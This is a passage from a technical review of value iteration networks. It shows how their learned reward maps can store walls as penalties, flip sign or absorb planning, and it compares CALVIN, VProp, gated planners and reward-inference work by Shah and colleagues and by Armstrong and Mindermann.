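| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grids, the fully convolutional network predicted single moves slightly better than the value iteration network, with an average loss of 0.09 against 0.11, but it reached the goal much less often. The planning structure evidently helps the value iteration network reach the goal.

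Tamar and colleagues also plotted the learned reward map for a sample grid. It is very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal, and a slightly negative constant everywhere else. The resulting values increase along routes around the obstacles and peak at the goal.

A harder test used aerial photographs of Mars. Each photograph covered a 16 × 16 grid, and a cell counted as an obstacle if its terrain contained a slope of 10 degrees or more. The network received only the photograph, the goal and the agent's position as input. It was trained on shortest paths, without elevation data or obstacle labels, and succeeded in 84.8% of runs. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on the true obstacle labels and gave its output to an exact planner, which succeeded in 90.3%.

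The reward map is still arguably good by any practical standard. It resembles what a person would draw, and it works on grids that the network never saw. The Mars result also shows that the encoder can find steep ground without anyone labelling it. All of this is good evidence that the encoder locates obstacles.

A map that looks right is much weaker evidence that its numbers are rewards in the ordinary sense. The reward map is the only route by which the picture reaches the planner, so any network of this design that avoids walls has to mark them there, though the marks could have the opposite sign, as the next section discusses. A map that looks right therefore shows that the network solved the task, which the success rates had already shown. The test grids also had the same sizes and the same kind of random obstacles as the training grids. Their walls were new, but the detours around them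 were not much longer than in training, and testing the size of the penalty requires longer detours.

### A wall as a price

Suppose the reward map subtracts 0.1 for each step and a further 5 for entering a wall cell, and the planner doesn't discount. A wall one cell thick separates the agent from the goal. Going through the wall reduces the total reward by an extra 5, while going round it reduces the total by 0.1 for each additional step.

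| Extra steps to go round | Extra cost of going round | Extra cost of going through | Planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 5 | Round |
| 49 | 4.9 | 5 | Round |
| 60 | 6.0 | 5 | Through the wall |

The planner routes the agent around the wall only if the detour adds fewer than 50 steps, which is the wall penalty divided by the penalty per step. If the detour is longer, the planner sends the agent into the wall, where a real agent would collide or get stuck.

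*Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) describes this failure as one of the main difficulties in moving planners to larger maps. On a grid of fixed size, detours have a maximum length, so a network can learn a penalty large enough for all of them. On a larger grid, detours can be longer, and the same penalty may be too small.

The demonstrations set only a lower limit on the wall penalty. If no detour in training needs more than 49 extra steps, penalties of 5, 50 and 5,000 all produce the expert's routes. Raising the penalty does reduce the loss slightly, because it lowers the probability that the softmax gives to moves into walls. But this effect fades as the probability approaches zero, so the final penalty depends on the learning rate and the length of the training run.

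Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a discount of 0.99 and a goal reward of 10, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, even if the agent walks forever. If entering a wall carries a penalty of 20 or more, going through it returns at most 10 − 20 = −10, so it is never better than a detour, however long. But training on short detours does little to push the wall penalty up to 20, and nothing ensures that the network's value kernels act as a discount below 1.

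The number of sweeps also matters, because the goal's value moves one cell per sweep. If an agent's only open path to the goal has 60 steps, the value can't reach the agent along that path in 36 sweeps. It may still reach the agent through the wall, in which case the planner never compares the two routes.

### Reading and editing the map

A reader can't tell from a reward of −5 whether a cell is impassable or just unpleasant. Deep mud that the expert would cross to save 60 steps, but not to save 12, could have the same number. The two need different treatment because a person in a hurry might choose to cross the mud but can't cross a wall. The Mars task blurs this distinction from the start, since its 10-degree limit is a rule about where a rover should go, but the grid treats steep cells as blocked.

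In one of the original experiments, Tamar and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in a grid where the environment itself gave −1 for falling into a hole, −0.01 for any other move and +1 for reaching the goal. There, a negative number at a hole does represent part of the true reward. A picture of the reward map alone doesn't show which kind of training produced it.

Their hierarchical version makes the reward layer even harder to interpret. A coarse planner computes values on a half-resolution copy of the map. The network then feeds these values into the fine planner's reward layer as an additional channel, so part of the fine planner's reward input is now the result of planning. The researchers again describe this as reward shaping. The change raised success on 28 × 28 grids from 97% to 98.1%.

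Some edits work as expected. If someone knocks a hole in a real wall, changing that cell's number to the one for open ground opens the passage in the plan as well. Other edits have side effects that the label "reward" gives no hint of:

- An editor who wants the agent to hurry raises the cost of a step from 0.1 to 0.5. The detour of 12 steps now costs 6, and the plan goes through the wall.
- An editor places a new reward of 8 inside a sealed room. The planner pays 5 to get in and expects a profit, although the agent can never collect it.
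- An editor replaces the map with the true rewards of a shortest-path task, a small cost per step and a bonus at the goal. These rewards have no special entry for wall cells, since nobody can enter one. The planner then ignores every wall.

The last edit resembles the repair of the two-state model, where combining correct rewards with learned transitions gave a worse plan. Using the learned reward map with transitions that already block moves into walls is safer, because the planner never enters a wall cell and so never uses the reward stored there.

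### Modelling blocked moves separately

Ishida and Henriques measured how well the penalties work in mazes, where the path between two neighbouring corridors can be long. They trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes of 15 × 15 cells. In 24.6% of states, at least one move into a wall scored at least as high as a possible move. The network had not learned to forbid collisions completely, and values leaked through walls from places that the agent could not reach directly. The agent also often got stuck at a false peak in the value map.

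Their own design, the Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network (CALVIN), has a separate component for blocked moves. It predicts a number $\hat A(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that action $a$ is available in cell $s$. A motion model $\hat P$, the same in every cell, describes where an available action leads. An unavailable action leads to a failure state with reward $\hat R_F$. For every action except "done", which ends the task, the score is

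$$Q(s,a) = \hat R_F\,\big(1-\hat A(s,a)\big) + \hat A(s,a)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'-s \mid a)\,\big[\hat R(a,s'-s) + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

If $\hat A$ is 0, everything behind the wall drops out of the formula and the score is $\hat R_F$, so a large reward there can no longer lead the agent to move into the wall. Like the wall penalty, the failure reward is limited on only one side. It must be low enough that even a very long walk to the goal does not score worse than failing at once.

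In the same test, CALVIN scored a blocked move above a possible one in only 1.6% of states. The success rates below are averages over three runs trained with the ordinary loss. The researchers also tested the Gated Path Planning Network, which replaces the maximum over actions with a recurrent network.

| Task in unseen mazes | Value iteration network | Gated Path Planning Network | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
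| Whole maze visible | 75.6% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| Agent has to explore | 3.6% | 8.5% | 48.0% |
| Agent also has to turn | 11.0% | 14.5% | 90.0% |

Giving more weight to training steps near the goal raised CALVIN's score in the exploration task to 92.2%, but hardly helped the other two networks. The first row fits the idea that walls are stored as penalties in the reward map, because mazes have longer detours than scattered obstacles, but it doesn't prove it. The value iteration network's runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points, so unstable training probably accounts for some of the gap. On photographs from a real robot in unseen rooms, CALVIN reached 47.6% and the value iteration network 45.0%, a difference that Ishida and Henriques call inconclusive.

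Besides the new component, CALVIN adds two losses that use the same demonstrations as the value iteration network. One compares the motion model's prediction with the agent's actual displacement at each step, which grounds the motion model. The other trains the availability scores to predict the expert's action. The expert's choice is only indirect evidence about availability, since an expert also avoids open moves that lead away from the goal. But across the many mazes and goals in the demonstrations, experts make almost every kind of open move and never walk into a wall.

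In the exploration task, removing the availability loss lowered CALVIN's success rate from 92.2% to 84.1%, and removing the motion loss lowered it to 8.3%. A separate transition component was therefore of little use in this task without the motion loss, which compares the component's output with real movements.

Ishida and Henriques describe CALVIN's rewards and values as fully interpretable. For walls, this claim is much more plausible than for the original design, since a reader can look at $\hat A$ instead of guessing from a penalty. But when the agent has to explore, CALVIN's reward map is high on cells the agent hasn't seen yet, even though the task gives no reward for exploring. The planner has no component for uncertainty about the goal's location, and the reward map encodes the incentive to explore, much as it encoded the walls in the earlier network.

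Another remedy is to keep the architecture and change the training data. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, mentions retraining the network online, with an expert correcting it in situations its own mistakes lead to. This should raise the penalty for a wall wherever it is too low, but it gives up the advantage of learning from a fixed set of safe demonstrations. The penalty would also still be too low for any detour longer than those in the new data.

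### Transitions that differ from cell to cell

Nardelli and colleagues had changed the transitions earlier. In their Value Propagation network (VProp), the encoder produces three numbers for each cell: a reward $r^{\text{in}}$ for entering it, a cost $r^{\text{out}}$ for leaving it, and a propagation factor $p$. One sweep computes

$$v_s \leftarrow \max\Big(v_s,\; \max_{s'}\big[\,p_s v_{s'} + r^{\text{in}}_{s'} - r^{\text{out}}_s\,\big]\Big),$$

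where $s'$ runs over the neighbours of $s$. A cell with $p$ near 1 lets value through, and one with $p$ near 0 blocks it.

This gives the network two ways to represent a wall. It can set a low propagation factor or charge a high cost for leaving the cell, and Nardelli and colleagues say that training on grids of limited size may produce either. Both fit the training grids, but only blocked propagation carries over to larger ones. Their second design, MVProp, removes the choice by propagating only positive rewards:

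$$v_s \leftarrow \max\Big(v_s,\; \max_{s'}\big[\,r_s + p_s (v_{s'} - r_s)\,\big]\Big).$$

Nardelli and colleagues trained all three networks by reinforcement learning, and give the average success rates of five runs with 90% confidence intervals:

| Grid | Value iteration network | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 (the original test set) | 63.6% ± 13.2 | 94.4% ± 5.6 | 100% |
| 32 × 32 | 15.6% ± 5.3 | 68.8% ± 27.2 | 100% |
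| 64 × 64 | 4.0% ± 4.1 | 53.2% ± 31.8 | 100% |

VProp's wide intervals on the larger grids would be expected if some runs learned to block propagation through walls and others learned to penalize entering them, but the success rates alone are not enough to confirm this. The value iteration network's low scores also have more than one possible cause, since Tamar and colleagues reached 82.5% with reinforcement learning on their own 16 × 16 grids.

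Even MVProp's walls let some value through, because $p$ comes from a sigmoid and never reaches exactly 0. Suppose free cells have $p = 0.95$, wall cells have $p = 0.001$, and only the goal has a reward. Going round the wall multiplies the goal's value by 0.95 for each extra cell, so after about 134 extra cells the result is smaller than the value that passes through the wall. In logarithms, this is the same as the price example, with 0.05 per free cell and 6.9 per wall cell. However, the maximum detour length is easier to raise here, since each further drop in the sigmoid's input reduces the value that passes through the wall.

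There are also transitions that no reward map can replace. *Universal Value Iteration Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls a task spatially invariant if an action has the same effect in every cell. The paper also introduces a chessboard maze, in which each action has opposite effects on grey and white cells. The value iteration network succeeded in 99.04% of ordinary mazes and 5.84% of chessboard mazes. In a third kind of maze, where the effect of an action varied irregularly from cell to cell, it succeeded in 2.69%.

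A wall makes a cell worth less, which one number per cell can represent. The chessboard changes only which action leads to each cell, not what the cell is worth. The network's readout uses the same weights in every cell, so it can't select the right action on both colours. The network predicted 46.64% of the expert's moves, about what we would expect if it were right on only one colour. Zhang and colleagues' design first estimates transitions by counting observed moves, and its success rates in the two altered mazes were 99.04% and 95.52%. But it ties transitions to positions, not to the map in the picture, so the reward still has to represent walls, which differ from map to map.

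Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, made the transitions depend on the map itself. A convolution layer looks at the patch around each cell and produces a separate kernel for it, and a softmax turns the kernel's weights into probabilities. The researchers also added training losses at intermediate sweeps, so that gradients could reach the early layers of a very deep network. They report these success rates by the length of the shortest path:

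| Maze | Shortest path (steps) | Value iteration network | With map-dependent kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 35 | 1–100 | 68.41% | 100% |
| 35 × 35 | 100–200 | 0% | 99.99% |
| 35 × 35 | 200–300 | 0% | 99.77% |
| 100 × 100 | 1–600 | 45.05% | 99.98% |
| 100 × 100 | 600–1,200 | 0% | 99.56% |
| 100 × 100 | 1,200–1,800 | 0% | 88.65% |

In a maze with paths this long, two cells on either side of a wall can be more than 1,000 steps apart, so a network that relied on penalties alone would need a wall penalty as large as the total penalty for all those steps. When Wang and colleagues put the old fixed kernel back into their deep network, performance fell considerably. They note that the additional losses can also hurt performance when the transition model is too simple, so the fixed kernel may not explain the whole drop.

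The change both helps and hinders anyone trying to read the reward map, because the network no longer has to store walls there but still can. It can block moves into walls through the kernels, penalize them in the reward map, or do some of each. All the losses still compare predicted moves with the expert's, so neither component is grounded. The new design plans much better than the original, but its training signal constrains where the walls are stored even less.

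Two planners from 2026 avoid this uncertainty because their designers chose where to store information about walls. Both use explicit graphs and do not descend from value iteration networks. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) describes a grid planner that gives each action a penalty of 1, plus 12 times the estimated probability that the cell ahead is a wall. This planner too will therefore plan a path through a cell with a wall probability of 1 if the detour takes more than 12 extra actions. But the wall estimates have their own array and the factor of 12 is written in the code, so a reader can tell a wall from a cell that is passable but undesirable.

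In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), the planner builds a reward map from its model's predicted probability of reward at each location. It spreads values only along transitions the agent has recently made. These transitions never include blocked moves, so the reward map doesn't need to encode walls. However, the planner can't find a route through a newly opened door until the agent has gone through it.

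## Value iteration networks: sign flips and an encoder that does the planning

The reward map in a value iteration network is only part of the reward calculation. The planner's reward kernels turn the map into scores, and because training adjusts the kernels along with the encoder, they can reverse the map's meaning.

### Scale, sign and channel mixing

In each sweep, the reward map affects a score only through the sum of $P^R_{a,\delta}\hat R_{s+\delta}$ over a cell and its neighbours. For any number $c$ other than zero,

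$$\sum_\delta \frac{P^R_{a,\delta}}{c}\,\big(c\,\hat R_{s+\delta}\big) = \sum_\delta P^R_{a,\delta}\,\hat R_{s+\delta}.$$

Multiplying the map by $c$ and dividing the reward kernels by $c$ leaves every score the same, on every picture and after any number of sweeps.

The encoder must be able to produce the multiplied map. Tamar and colleagues end their grid-world encoder with a single 3 × 3 filter and mention no activation function after it. If there is none, multiplying the filter's weights and any bias by $c$ produces that map. An activation that cuts off negative numbers would rule out a change of sign, but their plotted map contains both negative and positive numbers. A tanh, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1, would prevent exact rescaling but still allow a change of sign. Their website network ends in a tanh, but its transitions are fixed and the paper describes no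 trainable reward kernel that could cancel a sign change, so the sign is probably not free there.

The values can't change sign in the same way, because the planner keeps the highest score in each cell. If all the scores changed sign, it would keep what used to be the lowest. Rewards and values can only be scaled together by a positive factor, which the readout then divides out.

Even a number's position on the map is not completely fixed. Suppose every reward kernel uses only the number at the agent's own cell. If we shift the whole map one cell east and have the kernels use the eastern neighbour instead, each wall appears one cell east of its true position, but the kernels' outputs change only at the border.

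The grid-world network has one reward channel, but the general design allows several. Each cell then has a list of numbers $r_s$, and each kernel entry is a list of weights $p_{a,\delta}$. Any invertible matrix $M$ can mix the channels, because

$$\big(p_{a,\delta}M^{-1}\big)\big(M r_{s+\delta}\big) = p_{a,\delta}\,r_{s+\delta}.$$

With $l$ channels, this is a family of $l^2$ dimensions. Suppose one channel has 10 at the goal, another has −5 at each wall, and the planner gives both a weight of 1. An equivalent network could store the sum of the two channels in the first, with a weight of 1, and their difference, goal minus wall, in the second, with a weight of 0. Someone inspecting the second channel would see +5 at each wall and might think walls are rewarded, although this channel has no effect on the plan.

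A second channel also allows potential shaping. It can hold any potential the encoder can compute, with kernels that weight the destination by $\gamma$ and the current cell by −1.

### A goal worth −10

Setting $c = -1$ reverses the sign of every entry in the reward map. In the table below, the original network's reward kernels give the destination cell a weight of 1, and the flipped network's kernels give it a weight of −1. The scores are from the first sweep, when all values are still zero.

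| Destination | Original map | Score | Flipped map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Open ground | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Wall | −5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Open ground after an editor adds 20 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 20.1 | −20.1 |

The two networks behave identically until someone edits the reward map. Adding 20 to a cell attracts the agent in the original network but repels it in the flipped one. The flipped network marks the goal with −10, so an editor who mistakes that value for a hazard and sets it to 0 removes the goal.

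If the initial weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero, as they commonly do, half of all runs should end with a negative goal. Changing the sign of the encoder's last filter and of the reward kernels leaves the loss unchanged, so it only changes the sign of the gradients for those weights. Two runs that see the same data and initially differ only by this sign change will therefore differ only by it at every step, and their starting points are equally likely. This also holds for RMSProp, which Tamar and colleagues used, because it scales each gradient by its recent size, regardless of sign.

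In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) plotted the map of a trained value iteration network. The goal is positive and the walls are negative, as in the map that Tamar and colleagues plotted. Two plots are too few to show that this sign is more likely than the reverse, and researchers choose which runs to print.

This ambiguity is easy to remove. Ratios within the map don't depend on $c$, so the wall penalty of 5 is still 50 times the step penalty of 0.1 in the flipped network. A reader can determine the sign by applying the reward kernels to the map, which gives the same result in both networks. A designer can also fix one kernel weight at 1 before training.

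### An encoder that leaves the planner nothing to do

Knowing the kernels is less helpful if the encoder has already done the planning. Consider a grid where every move costs the same, and suppose the encoder can see the whole picture. It could output the optimal values as its "reward map":

$$\hat R_s = V^*(s), \qquad P^V_{a,\delta} = 0, \qquad P^R_{a,\delta} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \delta \text{ is the direction of } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

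The score for each move is then $Q_{a,s} = V^*(s+a)$, the optimal value of the neighbouring cell in that direction. If wall cells have very low values, the highest-scoring move is a step along a shortest path, so the policy is optimal. The planner contributes nothing because its value kernels are zero. Each sweep discards the previous sweep's result, so one sweep gives the same moves as 36.

Potential shaping can have a similar effect. If the potential equals the optimal values, every shaped value is zero, and a single sweep finds the best move.

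Suppose the goal is worth 10 and each step of distance multiplies this by 0.9. The map has 10 at the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Someone reading it as a reward map would conclude that the agent likes being near the goal. A new planner that treated the numbers as rewards, with a discount of 0.9, would never finish the task, because walking back and forth between two cells next to the goal earns 9 per step, for a discounted total of 90, while entering the goal earns 10 and ends the episode. Editing the map also fails. If someone writes a 20 into a distant cell to create a second goal, only an agent right next to that cell will respond.

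The grid-world encoder can't go this far. It computes each cell's number from a 5 × 5 patch of the picture, so the number can reflect a goal at most two cells away. The Mars network has a deeper encoder, but the goal image enters only before the last two layers, so the same limit applies. Within that range, the encoder can still do some of the planner's work, for instance by raising the numbers around the goal or lowering them in a small dead end.

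The fully convolutional network in the original comparison suggests how much planning an encoder could learn if it saw the whole map. This network has no planner, but its first layer spans the whole map. Like the planner, it outputs ten numbers per cell, and only those at the agent's position are used. It reached the goal in about three quarters of runs on the largest grids, so a wide encoder can learn a good part of the planning, but less reliably than a network with value iteration sweeps.

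In one experiment, Tamar and colleagues trained the reward component without planning. To save time on navigation of the full Wikipedia, they first trained the network with $K = 0$, then froze the rewards and trained the rest with $K = 4$. Because the first stage had no sweeps, each page's "reward" was trained to help choose links without planning, which is the job of a value. The finished network chose the wrong link 50.6% of the time, slightly less than the 52.0% of a baseline without a planner.

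Setting the value kernels to zero or changing $K$ in a trained network would test whether the planner is idle. If it is, neither change would alter the agent's moves. In the grid-world network, information can travel one cell per sweep plus the two cells that the encoder covers, so with the value kernels at zero the agent shouldn't be able to detect a goal more than three cells away. If it still heads for distant goals, the encoder must cover more cells than its designers think. A drop in success would show that the sweeps carry information across the map, but it wouldn't show that they perform value iteration, because many other computations also carry information across the map.

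### Evidence that the sweeps matter

Tamar and colleagues did not report either test, but they did compare their network with one whose weights were untied, meaning that each sweep had its own kernels. They ran the comparison on 16 × 16 grids with three amounts of training data:

| Training data | Shared kernels | Separate kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

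The untied network can represent everything the original can, since training could make all its kernels equal. Its lower success must therefore come from learning, and the gap is widest with the least data. If the networks didn't use their planners, only the last sweep's kernels would affect the output, and untying the others would make no difference. The drop is good evidence that the network learns to use a repeated computation, but it doesn't show what the numbers in that computation mean.

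The experiments by Lee and colleagues point the same way. They retrained networks with different numbers of sweeps on 15 × 15 mazes and measured from how many positions the predicted path had the shortest possible length. These are the results for 3 × 3 kernels and an agent that moves in four directions:

| Sweeps | Value iteration network | Gated Path Planning Network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6% | 66.2% |
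| 10 | 79.0% | 91.2% |
| 15 | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| 20 | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| 30 | 71.2% | 97.6% |

Both networks do badly with five sweeps, as expected if information about the goal has to travel from cell to cell. The value iteration network's drop at 30 sweeps is probably a training problem, since Lee and colleagues found that its accuracy often jumped up and down between passes through the data.

### Replacing value iteration

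The Gated Path Planning Network in the second column keeps the repeated local computation but drops almost everything specific to value iteration. Each cell has a vector of hidden numbers instead of a single value. In each step, a convolution combines the vectors of neighbouring cells, and an LSTM (a recurrent unit with gates that control how much old information to keep) updates each cell's vector. There is no maximum over actions. In preliminary tests, feeding the reward map into every step didn't help much, so Lee and colleagues removed that connection. The encoder's output now only initializes the computation, and no later step uses anything called a reward.

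The gated network found shortest paths more often than the value iteration network in every setting below. Each cell gives the value iteration network's result first and the gated network's second, each with its best kernel size and number of sweeps.

| Maze and training set | Four directions | Eight directions | Turn or go forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15, 10,000 mazes | 90.3% / 97.8% | 88.1% / 97.6% | 97.5% / 98.0% |
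| 15 × 15, 25,000 mazes | 93.9% / 99.2% | 96.3% / 98.8% | 98.4% / 99.3% |
| 15 × 15, 100,000 mazes | 97.3% / 99.9% | 97.1% / 99.7% | 98.9% / 99.9% |
| 28 × 28, 25,000 mazes | 93.0% / 98.3% | 95.0% / 97.8% | 93.8% / 99.0% |

It also learned faster. With four directions, it exceeded 95% after five passes through the data, a level the value iteration network never reached in the same test. Lee and colleagues conclude that a good path planner does not need the value iteration structure.

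They had expected the value iteration network's structure to help most when data are scarce, but with four or eight directions, the gated network's lead was largest with the fewest training mazes. They also point out that the value iteration network may be hard to train, which could hide a benefit of its structure. Still, the gated network, which has no reward in its later steps, navigates better, so good navigation can't be evidence that a network's reward map contains rewards.

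Lee and colleagues also tested both planners in mazes from the video game Doom, using first-person images taken at every position as input. This time they added a loss that compared the predicted layout with the true one, and gave the planner the predicted layout along with the goal. Even with this extra loss, the gated network did better than the value iteration network. On test mazes, it found shortest paths from 94.1% of positions with four directions and 94.5% with eight, compared with 79.0% and 84.6% for the value iteration network.

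### A map trained only through the planner

Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, chose not to train their robot's map on labels of free and blocked space. The robot uses a camera to find its way through an unfamiliar building. At each step, an encoder called the mapper turns the current image into a top-down map centred on the robot. It shifts the previous map to account for the robot's movement and averages it with the new one, weighted by its confidence in each. A hierarchical value iteration network then combines the map with the goal and selects an action. Training compared this action with the next step on a shortest path, and the mapper received gradients only through the planner.

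Gupta and colleagues afterwards trained simple readout functions on the map to find out what it contained. One predicted free space around the robot, including space behind a doorway that the robot had not entered. Others distinguished free space in a hallway from free space in a room. Gupta and colleagues present these results as example pictures and describe the free-space predictions as reasonably good. They give accuracy figures for a separate experiment, in which they trained the same kind of mapper directly to predict free space. It reached an average precision of 74.9% from colour images, compared with 56.1% for projecting depth measurements into a top-down view.

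The readouts are convincing evidence that the map contains the building's layout. They don't show how the planner uses it, because each readout learned from labels and would have learned to undo a flipped sign or mixed channels in the map. The hallway result also suggests that the map contains more than obstacles. A hallway is no more valuable than a room in this task, but it is more likely to lead to other places, so the mapper may be supplying knowledge about routes that one would expect the planner to hold.

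The navigation results were strong for the time. The simulated robot had 199 steps to reach goals up to 32 steps away. With colour images, it succeeded in 80.0% of runs, against 69.5% for a recurrent network without a map. With depth images, the two were nearly equal, at 89.3% and 88.5%. A conventional system that builds a geometric map and plans on it did slightly better than the learned system with depth images (90.7% against 88.7%) but far worse with colour images (17.7% against 80.6%). On a real robot, the policy trained in simulation succeeded in 68% of 50 runs.

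Gupta and colleagues also retrained the system with parts replaced. These success rates are for a limit of 39 steps:

| Version | Colour images | Depth images |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| Planner at a single scale | 63.0% | 79.5% |
| Shallow network instead of the planner | 58.6% | 79.0% |
| Single-scale planner with a projected depth map | not tested | 62.9% |

With depth images, removing the planner did not lower success. The mapper can't have been computing finished values, because it never receives the goal. More likely, a shallow network is enough to combine a good map with a nearby goal, and the full planner adds little unless the map is poor. Replacing the learned map with a projection of the depth measurements lowered success by 16.6 points with the same planner (last row). So the mapper mattered more than the planner in this system, even though the mapper learned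 only from gradients passed back through the planner.

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gradients help an encoder. Their system, MPAIL2, trains a robot arm from recorded observations of a task, without rewards or action labels. Its encoder learns only to make the next internal state predictable, and a separate loss trains the reward to be higher on demonstrations than on the robot's own attempts. In a simulated block-pushing task, the researchers also trained the encoder on the gradients of the reward and value losses, scaled to match the prediction gradient. In four of five runs, the internal states of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of training. During that time, the reward could not distinguish demonstrations from failed attempts, and the average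 number of successes per run fell from 244 to 100. Because the reward has its own loss and keeps changing as the robot improves, this is a warning about unstable training more than an example of non-identifiability. The reward's loss does determine the sign of the reward, however. On a real robot, untrained and trained reward networks correlated about equally strongly with how close the block ended to the goal, but the sign was random for the untrained networks and correct at every checkpoint for the trained reward.

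## A planner and a reward map learned together from behaviour

Most of the value iteration networks above had to navigate, so an odd reward map did little harm as long as the agent reached its goal. When the purpose is to find out what someone wants, the reward map is the result. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a value iteration network to model how a demonstrator plans, and used it to infer the demonstrator's reward.

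Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator plans well, apart from random noise, but people also make systematic errors. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that models this as noisy but rational behaviour may infer that the student likes losing sleep. Nobody can list all such biases in advance, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planning process from data.

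The network receives a picture of the walls and a reward map, and it outputs probabilities for the demonstrator's actions. The loss compares these probabilities with the demonstrator's policy. Each grid has its own reward map with one free number per cell, which gradient descent adjusts directly instead of training an encoder to produce the map. The program can train the network's weights alone, the maps alone, or both at once.

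The network's first layers turn their input, including the reward map, into what Shah and colleagues call a proxy reward, which the planning sweeps use. The researchers added an extra convolutional layer to this stage because it helped the network learn optimal planning in early tests. These layers can add the penalties for walls, so the reward map doesn't have to include them. They can also rescale, shift or reverse the map. At the end, the researchers read out the map as it is before it enters these layers.

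### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their planning. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward and the planner $p$ can be any function from rewards to policies. The pair fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $(p, R)$ fits $\pi$, because $p$ can return $\pi$ whatever reward it receives.

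The constant planner may look like a cheat, but it isn't the only odd solution. These pairs fit any policy:

- the constant planner, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else

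More generally, any planner $p$ has a negative, defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If $(p, R)$ fits, then so does $(-p, -R)$, because

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A person who maximises $r$ therefore behaves exactly like one who minimises $-r$. An assistant that settled on the second description and then tried to maximise $-r$ on the person's behalf would do as badly as possible.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the case where the demonstrator is known to be optimal. In that case, an unknown unit or an added constant in the reward is harmless, and optimal behaviour in a rich enough set of environments removes the other ambiguities.

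Preferring simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to compute $\pi$, so it can't be much simpler than $\pi$. The pairs in the list need only a few extra lines on top of a program for $\pi$, which puts them close to the minimum, and $(-p, -R)$ is about as complex as $(p, R)$. A realistic account of a person is probably longer than the absurd accounts, because it would have to record details such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. This last step is a conjecture with qualitative support, and the whole argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. They conclude that reward inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people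 want or how rational they are, which observation cannot supply.

A value iteration network can represent some of these solutions more easily than others. A constant planner would have to store a separate policy for every wall layout, and a few small kernels shared by all cells can't store that much. A reward minimiser needs only the sign-flipped kernels of the previous section. Inspecting the kernels would reveal the flip, but Shah and colleagues pass only the map to another planner, which doesn't have those kernels. The map could also hold the optimal values, since no encoder with a narrow view prevents it.

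### Two sets of assumptions

Shah and colleagues assume throughout that the demonstrator plans the same way in all similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough to identify the reward, because a demonstrator that minimises reward can plan just as consistently as one that maximises it. They therefore tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

Algorithm 1 assumes that the demonstrator's true reward is known in some tasks:

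1. Train the network's weights on those tasks, with the true rewards as its input.
2. Freeze the weights and fit a reward map to the behaviour in each remaining task.

Algorithm 2 assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on random grids with random rewards, and train the weights to imitate it.
2. Freeze the weights and fit a reward map to each of the real demonstrator's policies.
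3. Starting from these weights and maps, train both together.

Both algorithms first train the network on real reward maps, which teaches it how to interpret the numbers on a map. The loss in the last step of Algorithm 2 does nothing to preserve that interpretation. The assumption of near-optimality affects the result only through the starting point, which also determined the outcome in the reward chain.

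The tests used random grids of 14 × 14 cells. At least half the cells were free, and seven reachable cells had a reward, which could be negative. The agent could stay put or move in four directions, and a move sometimes went sideways. There were six kinds of simulated demonstrator:

- an optimal planner
- a myopic one, which sees only nearby rewards
- a naive one, which overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't anticipate giving in to temptation
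- a sophisticated one, which has the same weakness but plans around it
- an overconfident one, which underestimates the chance of slipping
- an underconfident one, which overestimates it

Each kind of demonstrator had two versions, one that took the action it estimated to be best and a noisy one that chose by softmax, for 12 demonstrators in total. Every method received 8,000 policies from each demonstrator. Algorithm 1 used 7,000 of them with known rewards and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The network ran ten sweeps, and the results are averages over ten random seeds.

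### Predicted actions and inferred rewards

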